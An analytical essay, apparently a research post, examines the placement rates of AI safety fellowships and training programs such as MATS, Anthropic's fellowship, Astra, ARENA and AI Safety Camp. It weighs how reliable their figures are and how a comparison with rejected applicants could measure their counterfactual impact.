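Alumni of earlier cohorts are more likely to have published papers and won grants, as expected, since they have had more time. Employment rates do not follow this pattern. The table lists 32 of the 33 people from summer 2025 as working at an AI safety organisation, although most of that cohort was only just starting the extension. MATS may have counted the fellowship itself as an employer, or the table may contain an error.

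The table's separate column for frontier AI companies also suggests an error. In every cohort, the percentages for safety organisations and frontier companies add up to more than 100%. Some overlap is possible, because a company like Anthropic could count as both. But the table also lists all 18 respondents from the summer 2025 extension as working at frontier companies, when they should have been doing funded research with MATS. Neither employment column is reliable enough to use as a placement rate.

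That leaves only the range in the written summary. It doesn't separate research from other jobs, and it comes from a self-selected group, a third of whom had barely finished the program or were still in it. Respondents most often thought MATS had helped them by improving their skills or strengthening their CVs, but this doesn't show how quickly they found work.

MATS said in 2026 that it was preparing an updated impact analysis, but it seems not to have published one by early December. If its records of where alumni work include start dates, it could calculate the time to first role for each cohort without another survey. Separate figures for people who took the extension would show whether they start work later only because of the extension itself, or also because they face another long search afterward.

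## How many fellows do the AI companies hire from their own fellowships?

Anthropic seems to be the only AI company that has published a hiring rate for its own safety fellowship. In autumn 2026, it reported that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts had joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. This figure counts only full-time hires, while MATS's 75% may include people living on stipends and grants. But it leaves out fellows who found research jobs elsewhere, and Anthropic has not published how long fellows waited for an offer.

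### From a pilot to more than 200 fellows

Anthropic announced its six-month fellowship pilot in December 2024, mainly for mid-career technical professionals who wanted to move into safety research. Anthropic's researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators over the previous year, and the company said several of its staff had started as collaborators like these. The pilot paid $2,100 a week, and Anthropic wanted every fellow to finish as first or joint first author of a paper.

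For the second round, in October 2025, Anthropic cut the basic term to about two months and offered four more months to fellows whose projects were going well. The May and July 2026 cohorts had a standard term of four months, with a possible extension. By then the stipend had nearly doubled.

Anthropic has also widened the fellowship's range of subjects. In September, USC Viterbi (2026), the University of Southern California's engineering school, told its students about five tracks starting in January 2027: AI safety, AI security, machine-learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. The school recommended them to recent and soon-to-be graduates, who are earlier in their careers than the people Anthropic intended the pilot for. Established technical leaders can now apply for a separate Anthropic Residency of six weeks to six months, according to cleverhack's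 *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), an online directory.

### The route from application to offer

A fellow in one of the 2026 safety cohorts went through these steps:

1. Constellation, which also runs Astra, took the application for Anthropic and managed the interviews. Applicants gave references, completed technical assessments and discussed research ideas.
2. Each fellow chose a project and shaped it with a mentor.
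3. The fellow worked on it full-time for four months, mostly with open-source models and public tools. Anthropic provided about $15,000 a month for computing, and a workspace in Berkeley or London.
4. By the end, the mentor had seen the fellow's work at close range, and there was usually a paper to judge as well.
5. Anthropic made some fellows a full-time offer. It promises this to nobody, though Anthropic tells applicants that strong performance may indicate a good fit.

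The fellowship excludes some people Anthropic could otherwise hire, because Anthropic sponsors visas for staff but not for fellows, who need their own permission to work in the US, the UK or Canada.

An employer can learn much more about someone from months of work than from an interview. For the October 2025 cohort, Anthropic gave applicants a 90-minute coding test, a 55-minute technical interview, a 15-minute research discussion, and a five-hour take-home project followed by a 30-minute review. That is a little over eight hours, plus references, compared with nearly 700 hours in a four-month fellowship. In that time a mentor can see whether someone drops an idea that isn't working, or checks a result that looks too good. Anthropic told the same applicants that outside collaborations had given its teams "substantial evidence that someone might be a good hire". The fellow also learns what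 the work is like, and may decide not to pursue it.

Anthropic has not explained how it makes the final hiring decision, or whether fellows skip some of its ordinary interviews. In August 2025, it wrote that the fellowship and similar programs had recently led to most of the new hires on its Alignment Science team, and most of the team's papers. The pilot cohort was due to finish in September, so either some fellows had offers before the program ended, or most of those hires came through the other programs.

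The fellowship would be an expensive way to recruit if hiring were its only purpose. The stipend and computing budget come to about $127,000 per fellow. At a hiring rate of 35%, that is up to $360,000 per hire, before counting mentors' time. But Anthropic also gets research from the fellows it doesn't hire, so it can justify taking on many more fellows than it has jobs for.

### What the hiring rates mean

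Anthropic has changed both the outcome it reports and the group it reports on. Built In, a technology careers site, gives another range for offers.

| Where the figure appeared | Group | Hiring | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement of the May and July 2026 cohorts | First cohort | Over 40% joined Anthropic full-time | Over 80% produced papers |
| Job postings, early 2026 | "Previous cohorts" | Over 40% received a full-time offer | Over 80% produced papers |
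| Built In, undated | Previous cohorts | 25–50% received a full-time offer | – |
| Announcement of the January 2027 cohort | Past cohorts | Over 35% joined Anthropic to work full-time on AI safety | Over 65% published work |

The difference between receiving an offer and joining can't fully explain the drop from 40% to 35%, because Anthropic had already reported that over 40% of the first cohort *joined*. If 40% had only received offers, one in eight of them turning Anthropic down would have brought the share who joined to 35% without any change in hiring.

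The early 2026 postings probably describe little more than that first cohort, so they and the announcement may describe the same few people. Anthropic used the plural "previous cohorts" in the security track posting, which had a January 12 deadline. But the only other cohort known to have started by then was the October 2025 one, and its extended fellowships ran until April.

If the pilot had 10 to 15 fellows as planned, "over 40%" could mean as few as five to seven people. One person more or fewer would change the rate by 7 to 10 percentage points, more than the gap between 40% and 35%.

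"Over 40%" and "over 35%" are also minimums, so a constant rate of 42% would fit both. But the overall rate has probably fallen below 40%, because organisations usually advertise the highest round number they can. The published figures don't show the size of the drop, which could be from 41% to 39% or from 49% to 36%.

The share of fellows who publish seems to have fallen further. Around the middle of 2026, Anthropic stopped attributing the 80% figure to its "previous cohorts". The version that the University of Chicago sent its graduate students attributes it to "one of our earlier cohorts", which suggests that other cohorts had not matched it. A decline could have harmless causes. Current fellows have four months to write a paper, while pilot fellows had six, and anyone who finished in September had little time to publish by October. "Produced papers" and "published work" also may not mean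 the same thing.

Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* is more useful for planning because it gives a range, 25–50%, instead of a minimum. If the range refers to separate cohorts, only a quarter of fellows in the lowest cohort got an offer, and fewer may have joined. A future fellow might reasonably expect a chance within that range. An applicant's odds are far lower, since the cleverhack directory repeats a May 2026 estimate that Anthropic accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants. If 35% of those fellows joined Anthropic, about one applicant in 180 would get a job there.

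### More hires at a lower rate

Even if the rate has fallen, Anthropic is almost certainly hiring many more fellows than it did at first. If all of the 200 or more participants count as past fellows, Anthropic has hired more than 70. The cohort that started in July had probably not finished when Anthropic published the figure, so there may be fewer past fellows. If there were 150, Anthropic would have hired at least 53.

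The share of fellows hired can fall while the number hired rises. In an invented example, Anthropic hires 6 of the 14 fellows in its first cohort, or 43%, and 65 of the next 186, or 35%. The rate drops by eight points, but more than ten times as many of the later fellows are hired. The overall rate is 35.5%, almost the same as for the later fellows alone, because the first cohort is too small to affect it much.

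A company can add fellowship places faster than permanent jobs, because a place needs some of a mentor's time each week and a few months of funding, while a job needs a team with an opening and a salary for years. Other possible explanations are that larger cohorts include weaker candidates, or more students who go back to finish a degree. The latest figure is also for fellows who joined to work on AI safety, so it may exclude people hired for other work. If Anthropic included people who had only just finished, some of them may still get an offer.

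The falling hiring rate matters more to someone about to start a fellowship, but the growing total is more useful for judging whether more people are entering the field this way.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's first fellows started on September 14, 2026, and are still in the program. OpenAI gives them a monthly stipend, computing support, mentors and credits for its models, but no access to its internal systems. They can work remotely or at Constellation in Berkeley, and are expected to produce a substantial output such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset.

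OpenAI did not announce how many fellows it would take, and its announcement doesn't mention jobs after the program. The program ends in February, so a one-year hiring rate can't be calculated before 2028. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced the program hours after *The New Yorker* reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams. OpenAI still has safety researchers, some of whom mentor the fellows, but it hasn't indicated how many more it wants to hire.

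Neither Google DeepMind nor Meta seems to publish hiring figures for a safety fellowship of its own. Some of Google DeepMind's safety researchers supervise newcomers through MATS instead. For example, MATS lists Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist on the company's AGI Safety & Alignment team, as a mentor in London. Google DeepMind can get to know possible recruits this way too, but any it hires are counted in MATS's totals, which don't show how many fellows joined their mentor's employer.

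### Astra as a comparison

Astra is a useful comparison because its operator, Constellation, doesn't build AI models. Fellows spend five months in Berkeley on a stipend of $8,400 a month, and those in the technical stream get about $15,000 a month for computing, the same as Anthropic's fellows. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, over 80% of the first cohort now work full-time in AI safety roles.

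Constellation counts full-time safety roles at any organisation, while Anthropic counts only the fellows it hired itself, so their figures aren't evidence that Astra is twice as good as Anthropic's program at getting people jobs. If 35% of Anthropic's fellows joined the company and another 45% found safety jobs elsewhere, the two programs would have the same result.

Astra's figure also includes jobs outside research. The program has a strategy and governance stream, and one former fellow, Michael Chen, went straight into METR's policy team. Constellation has not published the size of the first cohort or how many of its members do technical research.

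The first cohort has also had plenty of time to find work. Two former fellows, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, started a project at Astra that became *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast from April 2025, so they must have finished the fellowship before then. Constellation repeated the 80% figure in *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, its call for technical fellows to start in September 2026. The figure therefore probably describes people a year or more after the program, and it doesn't show how many had a job after three months.

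Like Anthropic, the organisations that host Astra fellows hire people they have supervised, so a fellowship can lead to a job with the mentor's employer even if no AI company runs it. Constellation, which runs Astra, expects many fellows to join participating organisations and has staff who help the others find work. Aryan Bhatt worked at Astra with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. Bhatt then joined Redwood and now runs a team there.

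### Do these fellowships steer people to the companies?

Some people in AI safety object that such programs supply researchers to the companies whose technology worries them. Fellows spend months working on a company's research questions with mentors from its staff, and may then find it natural to accept a well-paid job there. Nonprofits and government institutes have trouble competing for these researchers.

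Anthropic's recruitment criteria give this objection some support. For the pilot, Anthropic looked for people who were excited to keep doing safety research after the fellowship. By the second round, it also wanted people who "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic". Fellows in two of the newer tracks, reinforcement learning and machine-learning systems, learn skills that are at least as useful for making models more capable as for making them safer.

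Defenders can reply that most fellows don't seem to join Anthropic. If the true rate is close to 35%, nearly two thirds went elsewhere, and Anthropic says it has supported "many more" to work full-time on safety at other organisations. Most fellows also publish their research and mainly use tools available to outsiders, so other researchers can build on the results no matter who employs the fellows next.

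Anthropic hasn't published where the other fellows went, which weakens this reply. "Many more" could mean that more fellows found safety jobs elsewhere than at Anthropic, in which case over 70% would have a safety job, but it probably means "many others". Some may be at METR, in a PhD program, at a rival AI company or still looking for work. For Astra, Constellation names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the first cohort's employers, alongside nonprofits and government institutes, but doesn't say how many fellows each hired.

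It would help to know how many of the fellows Anthropic hired are still there, and how many still work on safety. But even a complete list of employers wouldn't show how much the fellowship steers people toward Anthropic, because people who already want to work there are more likely to apply.

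## What do the smaller programs report, and how often does one fellowship lead to another?

Among the smaller programs, LASR Labs reports the highest figure, with 90% of its alumni in AI safety or security work, and ARENA reports the lowest, with 4 of 27 participants in its autumn 2025 bootcamp having a full-time safety position lined up. The two figures aren't comparable because ARENA counted on the last day of the course and LASR Labs doesn't say when it counted. None of the figures below shows how many months graduates took to find a salaried research job. Some graduates took another fellowship first, including about one in nine in the largest dataset on fellows' careers.

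### Claims with and without a denominator

| Program | Reported outcome | Out of | When counted | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs | 90% went on to work in AI safety or security | Not given | Not given | Recruitment posts |
| BlueDot Impact, current claim | 25% "land impactful roles" | Not given | Within six months | BlueDot's publicity |
| BlueDot Impact, 2022 course | 37% working on AI safety, up from 5% | 342 people offered a place | When BlueDot wrote it up | Blog post |
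| ARENA, spring 2025 | 8 with full-time safety work lined up | 28 participants | Last day | Impact report |
| ARENA, autumn 2025 | 4 with full-time safety work lined up | 27 participants | Last day | Impact report |
| AI Safety Camp, camps 4–6 | 8 plausibly changed career | 101 participants | By January 2024 | External assessment |
| Pivotal | Employers named, no rate | 129 alumni | – | Recruitment post |
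| ERA | 27 alumni named, no rate | Over 200 fellows | – | Alumni page |

LASR Labs repeated its 90% figure in the call for its January 2027 cohort and added that some alumni are doing safety research in PhD programs. Cohorts have 12 to 16 people, so two or three graduates without safety work would lower a cohort's rate to about 80%.

BlueDot Impact's 25% is harder to use because, as Thomas-Walters points out in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role or explain how it arrived at the number. Its older figure of 37%, from *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact*, is much better. Staff read the applications of all 342 people they had accepted and judged that 18 were already working on AI safety. They later checked each person's LinkedIn profile, website and blog posts for signs of safety-motivated work. This method provides a baseline and doesn't depend on survey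 responses. But a blog post can be a sign of safety-motivated work, so the 37% probably includes people who weren't paid for it.

Pivotal Research names about ten places its alumni have gone, including the UK AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind and "Anthropic's Fellowship", which is another training program. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* features 27 of more than 200 fellows. The list is partly out of date, since it places one former fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) while a profile higher up the same page places her at Microsoft. Lists like these show that some alumni get good jobs but give no information about the rest.

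Thomas-Walters also audited SPAR and PIBBSS, a fellowship that recruits researchers from other sciences, but the post quotes no placement rate for either.

### ARENA asks on the last day

ARENA surveys its participants before the course and again on the final day, while everyone is still present. It therefore gets answers from the whole cohort, which almost no alumni survey does, but before most people have had a chance to find work.

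In spring 2025, 8 of ARENA's 28 participants had confirmed offers to start or continue full-time technical safety work within four months. ARENA says most of them already had these offers when they arrived and came to improve their skills for the roles, mainly as research scientists or doctoral students. Another 19 were applying for full-time safety roles or planning to.

In the autumn, 4 of 27 ARENA participants had a confirmed position, and one more had found an appealing part-time role. According to ARENA, 15 were already applying for alignment jobs and 8 planned to start after the course. At least two people were in recruitment processes they had begun because of the bootcamp. Most participants therefore begin their job search around the end of ARENA, so the 4 in 27 figure doesn't measure how many eventually succeed.

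ARENA may still help people find jobs sooner. The autumn participants guessed that they would have needed almost 11 weeks to learn the material alone, compared with the four or five weeks they spent in London. If they were right, the course lets them apply for jobs six or seven weeks sooner. But these are guesses by people who had just enjoyed the course (they rated it 8.9 out of 10), and they don't show that anyone was hired sooner.

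### The outside assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp is a part-time online program in which small teams work on a project with a research lead. Its organisers paid the consultancy Arb Research to evaluate it, and Holton and Yagudin (2024) published the results in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*. Arb's directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are alumni of the camp and commented on the draft, though Holton investigated independently.

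Holton wanted to know how many people had become safety researchers who otherwise wouldn't have. The main estimate came from tracking 101 participants in camps 4 to 6, which took place online and long enough ago for later work to show up:

1. Find everyone who had no publications on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one afterwards, ignoring the camp project and anything that grew out of it. This left 21 people.
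2. Remove those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, since they might have been heading that way anyway. This left 8 people, or 7.9%.

A survey gave a wider spread. Of 24 respondents, 4 (17%) called the camp pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another 8 called it a nudge in a direction they were already going. If the camp converted none of the people who didn't reply, the rate falls to 4 in 249, or 1.6%. Holton settled on 5–10%, with 70% confidence. The cost then follows from a simple formula:

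*Cost per new researcher* = cost of the camp ÷ (participants × conversion rate)

For 100 participants, a cheap camp costs about $60,000 and an expensive one about $300,000. The cost per researcher ranges from about $6,000, if the camp is cheap and 10% of participants become researchers, to about $60,000, if it is expensive and 5% do.

Counting publications misses engineers who never write papers and includes students and volunteers, so the 7.9% isn't a rate of paid employment. The second step also excludes anyone with research experience, though some of them may have changed direction because of the camp. Arb's example of a typical researcher produced by the camp is Leech, who co-founded Arb.

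Even so, the assessment is unusually informative, partly because it also reports that 17 of the 24 respondents in the same survey (71%) worked in AI safety or had a side project in it. This more flattering figure describes what respondents were doing, while the 8% figure tries to count the people whose careers the camp changed.

### ML4Good's assessment

ML4Good runs free eight-day residential bootcamps with a technical track and a governance track. Carolina Oliveira, who worked there at the time, said in an interview with Gaspar that the founder had also tried hackathons, online courses and talks, but that for the same money the bootcamp persuaded more people to work on AI safety full-time.

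The audit by Thomas-Walters prompted ML4Good to publish an impact assessment in 2026 that it had originally used in a funding application. In a comment under the audit, ML4Good said the assessment includes the survey's response rate, an attempt to extrapolate to people who didn't reply, the full cost per outcome, and caveats beside the headline figure. ML4Good also chose its outcome measures before it surveyed alumni, so it couldn't pick the most impressive one after seeing the answers.

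The extrapolation addresses the main weakness of MATS's 2024 survey, which is that the alumni who didn't reply may have done worse than those who did. ML4Good has not compared its graduates with rejected applicants but intends to for its next cohort.

### Why the rates can't be ranked

LASR Labs would have a higher placement rate than ML4Good even if the two programs taught equally well, because its participants start closer to getting a job. LASR Labs is a late-stage fellowship that looks for applicants who want to join a technical safety team within the next year, and its past participants include engineers with ten years at Google. ML4Good is an eight-day bootcamp for people who want to move into the field.

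Who a program admits may strongly affect its placement rate. ARENA taught essentially the same course at both of its 2025 bootcamps, yet the share of participants with a position lined up fell from 29% in the spring to 15% in the autumn. The spring group of 28 included eight people who were already alignment researchers and one undergraduate, while the autumn group included one alignment researcher and four undergraduates. With numbers this small, chance may also have played a part, so the drop is weak evidence that the course got worse.

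Selectivity differs just as widely. BlueDot offered places to 76% of applicants in 2022 (342 of 450). ARENA doesn't state an acceptance rate, but its reports imply about 9% for the spring (33 of roughly 350) and 11% for the autumn (31 of roughly 280). Pivotal takes around 3%. A commenter on Arb Research's assessment recalled that AI Safety Camp admitted about 80% of applicants in 2018, and argued that the camp therefore shouldn't be compared directly with MATS.

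One of the camp's organisers went further and rejected the idea that each program is a stage in a pipeline. Established academics and working software engineers join the camp alongside beginners. Some people attend more than once, and a research lead from one year came back as an ordinary participant the next. An average over such a mixed group doesn't describe any particular kind of applicant.

Someone who has worked with ML4Good commented that a cohort of 15 exists mostly for its best three participants, who often achieve more than the other twelve combined. If the organisers share that view, they may consider the program successful despite a mediocre placement rate.

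The programs could make their figures more comparable by reporting participants' starting level, as BlueDot did in 2022. An outsider can learn more from a rise from 5% to 37% than from a figure of 90% with no starting level, but still can't tell how much of the rise the course caused.

### Clay's dataset of fellowship alumni

In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay analysed the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships that could plausibly lead straight to a job. Of these, 80 (12.4%) had done another fellowship beforehand and 72 (11.1%) did another afterwards.

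| Fellowship | Profiles | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos Network | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| Tarbell and IAPS | 33 | 15.2% | 0% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

The rows add up to 665, probably because some people appear under two fellowships. The difference between MATS and ERA is too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain differences involving the smaller programs, since the 9.7% for PIBBSS represents three people.

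Clay was surprised that so few fellows had done an earlier program, and concluded that fellowships mostly recruit from outside the usual sequence. Among fellows who had attended more than one program, MATS overlapped most often with SPAR (13 people), followed by AI Safety Camp (9) and ARENA (7). So some people do move from beginners' projects to MATS, but most MATS fellows in the data don't seem to have taken that route. Some may have left a short or part-time course off their profiles.

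Clay's dataset includes 218 MATS participants, roughly half of the 446 people who had taken part by about December 2025. It also includes 67 people from Pivotal, about half of its current alumni total, and 84 from ERA, at most 42% of its fellows. Some of the missing people joined after Clay collected the data, but if the others are missing because they left the field and stopped updating their profiles, the sample makes graduates' outcomes look better than they are.

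Clay also included people who were still in a fellowship and so couldn't yet have done another. Recent graduates had also had little time to do a second one. The share who eventually do so is therefore probably higher than 11.1%.

Clay estimated from the same data that 80% of alumni now work in AI safety and that about another 4.5% worked at frontier AI companies outside their safety teams. The 80% matches MATS's claim about its own alumni but only weakly supports it. Clay used AI tools to extract the information, judged by eye what counted as safety work, and asked readers to treat the results as directional. About a third of the entries come from GovAI, Talos and IAPS, which focus on policy, and Tarbell, which trains journalists. ERA and Pivotal have policy fellows too, so the 80% isn't a placement rate for technical research.

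### Is a second fellowship a bad sign?

Clay thought that a repeat rate above 10% didn't seem very efficient. All nine programs are meant to be late-stage, so a graduate who needs another one arguably didn't get what the first was supposed to provide. Places are also scarce, so when Pivotal admits someone who has already completed ERA, it turns away another applicant who may never have had a mentor.

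A commenter on Clay's post saw nothing wrong with the figure, reasoning that if a fellowship provides money and a mentor during a career change, some people will need three months and others will take two fellowships to get six. Another commenter, who had applied to several of the programs, regarded MATS and GovAI as more senior than ERA, Pivotal and Talos. On that view, moving from ERA to GovAI is a step up. In Clay's data, 13 people did both ERA and GovAI, tied with MATS and SPAR for the most of any pair, but the count doesn't show which program they did first.

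The second reading fits the differences between programs better. ERA fellows were twice as likely to do another fellowship afterwards as to have done one before, while for MATS fellows it was the other way round, as we would expect if people use ERA to prepare for something more advanced.

MATS's low repeat rate is also partly due to its extension phase, which most fellows now take and nobody counts as a second fellowship. Fellows at programs without an extension have to apply elsewhere to get the same amount of time, and are then counted among Clay's 72. Pivotal Research now offers up to six months of extra funding and accepted about 90% of those who applied for it in a recent cohort, so its repeat rate may fall without its graduates finding jobs any sooner.

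On either reading, the extra time has a downside for the fellow. One commenter on Arb Research's assessment had left a job, spent four months on AI Safety Camp while taking an introductory course, and then attended MATS 2.0 and 2.1. They then did independent research for about a year and had funding for another eight and a half months. They had been doing safety research almost continuously and would count as a success in most of the programs' figures, but they didn't mention a salaried job.

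Clay shares the raw data on request, so someone could help settle the question by checking what the 72 people did after their second fellowship. If most of them now have research jobs, the extra months would look like a reasonable part of the transition, but if many went on to a third program or a short grant, Clay's worry about inefficiency would look justified.

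## Would the graduates have found these jobs anyway?

Some graduates probably would have, but nobody knows how many. No AI safety training program seems to have published a comparison between its graduates and similar people who didn't take part. Without one, we can't work out how much of what graduates achieved was due to the program. Most of the evidence is graduates' own opinions of how much a program helped them.

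### How selection raises a placement rate

A program can reach a high placement rate by admitting people who would soon have found jobs anyway. Suppose one program admits experienced researchers, 60% of whom would have had a safety job within eighteen months without it, and 65% of its graduates get one. Another admits beginners, only 5% of whom would have had such a job, and 25% of its graduates get one. The program for researchers has a much higher placement rate, but it adds 5 safety researchers per 100 participants, while the beginners' program adds 20.

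Competitive fellowships look for much the same things as employers. MATS scores applicants on research and engineering skills, and found that references from AI safety organisations were more closely linked to selection than any other kind of reference. An applicant with such a reference already knows someone in the field who thinks well of them.

After BlueDot Impact's 2022 course, the share of participants working on AI safety rose from 5% to 37%, an increase of 105 people. When BlueDot reviewed the course, it tried to account for those who would have entered the field anyway. In their applications, 85 of the 105 had already described tentative plans to enter the field, and BlueDot claims only to have helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them. The other 20 had shown no interest in an AI safety career, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the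 course. Counting only those 20, the course redirected the careers of at most 6% of its 342 participants. Arb Research reached a similar figure, 5–10%, for AI Safety Camp.

The 6% could be too low, since some of the 85 might never have carried out their plans without the course. It could also be too high, since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 could have drawn some of the 20 into the field by itself.

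### What the 2026 audit found

Funders had put at least $70 million into AI safety training programs by the time Thomas-Walters audited 17 of them. None of the 17 had published a comparison group, such as rejected applicants, matched outsiders or a randomised control. One had published its full cost per outcome, two had published a survey response rate, and two had included some caveats beside their headline figure. Thomas-Walters, who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programs, used AI to find each program's claims and then checked every figure against the live page.

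According to the audit, Clay asked for research on counterfactual impact in January 2024 and nobody has done it since. The research does still seem to be missing, but the date is wrong. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which contains the request, covers 218 MATS participants, and Clay estimated that the dataset included only a third to a half of all alumni. MATS had taken only about 200 people by January 2024. A reader also compared Clay's figure with MATS's total of 446, which dates from around December 2025. The request has therefore probably gone unanswered for about a year, not nearly three.

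The audit also overstates how uniform the programs are. It claims that every program that discusses its counterfactual effect relies on participants' own reports, but BlueDot compared people's applications with their later careers, and Arb Research independently looked into the careers of 101 AI Safety Camp participants. It also claims that all 17 programs reject a large majority of applicants, but BlueDot offered places to 76% of its applicants in 2022. And it gives MATS's cohort size as 60, about half the current number, which matters because larger cohorts make a proper comparison easier.

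Better unpublished evidence may exist. Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS, has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of Coefficient Giving's staff, cites the funder's surveys as evidence that past programs had large effects on people who now work on AI safety. But surveys of people already in the field can't measure how many others attended a program and never entered the field. The respondents also can't be sure how they would have fared without a program.

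### What MATS alumni believe

In MATS's 2024 survey, 78% of responding alumni said their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. MATS doesn't report how many chose "possibly". The figure doesn't show whether alumni would have found jobs anyway, because the question was about publications, most often posts on the online forum LessWrong. A paper written for a MATS project depended on MATS, but its author might have written a different paper elsewhere.

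In the same survey, 10% reported that MATS had sped up a publication by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. If only the 68% of respondents who had published answered this question, the 10% is about five people. These figures suggest that some alumni believe they published sooner, but they don't measure how much MATS shortened anyone's job search.

The survey's best evidence on jobs is that only 8% of alumni who had got past a first round of interviews thought MATS had not contributed to their progress. One alumnus wrote that a workshop paper from MATS had led directly to a job in alignment. MATS therefore probably helped many of these people, but they could still have found jobs without it.

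MATS also found that 30% of respondents would have taken part without any stipend. Thomas-Walters considers this possibly the most significant finding in the report, because people that motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. But the 30% may also include people who thought they badly needed the program, since someone who expected to get a research job without MATS would have little reason to work there unpaid. We can't tell which reading is right without knowing what these respondents expected to do otherwise.

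In the 2025 survey, MATS asked *how* the program had helped:

| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from the mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |

MATS claims in its summary that respondents named skills less often than connections and credentials, although skills come first in its table. But a CV, connections and a reference mainly help an employer notice a candidate, and respondents named these three, combined, more than twice as often as skills. This matters for whether the graduates are adding to the field or just getting ahead of other applicants.

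### Comparing fellows with near-miss applicants

Thomas-Walters proposes following up near-miss applicants, people the program rejected but who scored just below the cutoff. If the difference between the last person in and the first person out is mostly luck, the near-misses show roughly what would have happened to the weakest fellows without the program. The comparison could work like this:

1. The program chooses its outcome, such as full-time safety work eighteen months after the admission decision, and publishes it before anyone sees the data.
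2. Staff retrieve the old application scores and take, say, the 40 fellows closest to the cutoff and the 40 closest rejected applicants.
3. Someone who doesn't know who got in looks up all 80 people on LinkedIn and elsewhere, and records what they were doing at eighteen months.
4. The analyst subtracts one employment rate from the other. If 65% of the fellows and 50% of the near-misses have safety jobs, the estimated effect is 15 percentage points.

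A more careful version, called regression discontinuity, also accounts for higher scorers' tendency to do better anyway. The analyst plots employment against application score, fits a line on each side of the cutoff, and measures the gap in employment between the two lines at the cutoff. Researchers have used this design to study early-career research grants and a start-up accelerator.

None of this requires a survey or changes to a cohort. But programs collected the scores to choose fellows, so Thomas-Walters advises getting applicants' consent or documenting a legal basis before using the scores for research.

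### How many people the comparison needs

Suppose the true effect is a rise from 50% to 65%, and the analyst wants an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula gives:

*People needed in each group* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ (0.65 − 0.50)² ≈ 167

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The terms in the second bracket measure how much employment varies between people in each group.

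With only 40 people in each group, a study would have about a 28% chance of detecting a 15-point effect. Even if it found a gap of exactly that size, the margin of error would be about 21 points either way, so the program might still have slightly harmed people's prospects. To get a large enough sample, MATS would need five cohorts of 40 fellows, ARENA about six cohorts, and LASR Labs, even using every participant, at least eleven. By then the job market and the program would both have changed, so Thomas-Walters recommends pooling data across programs. But a pooled study gives an average effect and can't show which programs work.

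Regression discontinuity needs a larger sample because, near the cutoff, an applicant's score is closely related to whether they got in, and the analyst has to separate the effects of the two. If scores are spread evenly on both sides, it needs four times as many people, or about 670 in each group.

MATS could do a cruder study on its own, comparing the 126 people it offered places in summer 2026 with the 63 on its waiting list. Two rounds of that size would give about an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference. The comparison would overstate the program's effect, because the group offered places includes the very best applicants as well as those who barely got in. Some people on the waiting list may also have received a place later.

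Another difficulty is that many applicants who narrowly miss a place probably join another fellowship or get in on a later attempt. MATS says about a quarter of its summer 2026 applicants had applied before. If 40% of the rejected applicants soon do something equally useful, a true benefit of 15 points shows up as a gap of only 9, and the study needs about 460 people in each group to detect it. The smaller gap is still useful to applicants, because it measures how much a rejection sets back someone who keeps trying.

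Cost shouldn't be a serious obstacle to surveying rejected applicants. One commenter on the audit suggested paying them $50 each to report what they are doing now. Paying 167 people would come to $8,350, less than half of the $19,200 stipend MATS offers each fellow for winter 2027.

### Are rankings near the cutoff mostly luck?

Thomas-Walters supports the claim that they are by citing a reassessment of 60 junior researchers. It appears near the end of LawrenceC's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023), which encourages people not to take rejections too seriously. An anonymous senior researcher listed junior people they had met before 2021 who were already motivated by AI safety. For each person, the senior researcher guessed how promising they had seemed at the time, then rated how promising they seemed now.

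The average change in rating was only 0.05 on a ten-point scale, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37, which is large given that most scores fell between 5 and 8. If the changes followed a bell curve, two people who started one point apart would have swapped places about 30% of the time. The two people with the highest later ratings had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

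This is weak evidence about fellowships. It comes from one person's impressions after a single meeting, while MATS has CVs, references and often work tests. The researcher also reconstructed the first ratings from memory, knowing how people had turned out, which probably made the first impressions look more accurate than they were. Some of the change may also be real, since people improve at different rates.

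MATS's own records are more relevant. MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* compares empirical applicants who reached the mentors, randomly pairing one whom a mentor ranked with one whom nobody ranked. The ranked applicant had the higher application score in 68% of pairs, against 50% by chance.

The share of applicants whom mentors ranked does not rise steadily with score. MATS's *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* divides these applicants into tenths by score. Mentors ranked 38% of the top tenth, 30% of the third tenth from the bottom and 2% of the fourth from the bottom. They also ranked 19% of the bottom tenth, although MATS concludes that the lowest scorers essentially never get ranked. The difference between the third and fourth tenths is too large to be chance, so either mentors were responding to something other than the score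 or the data contain an error.

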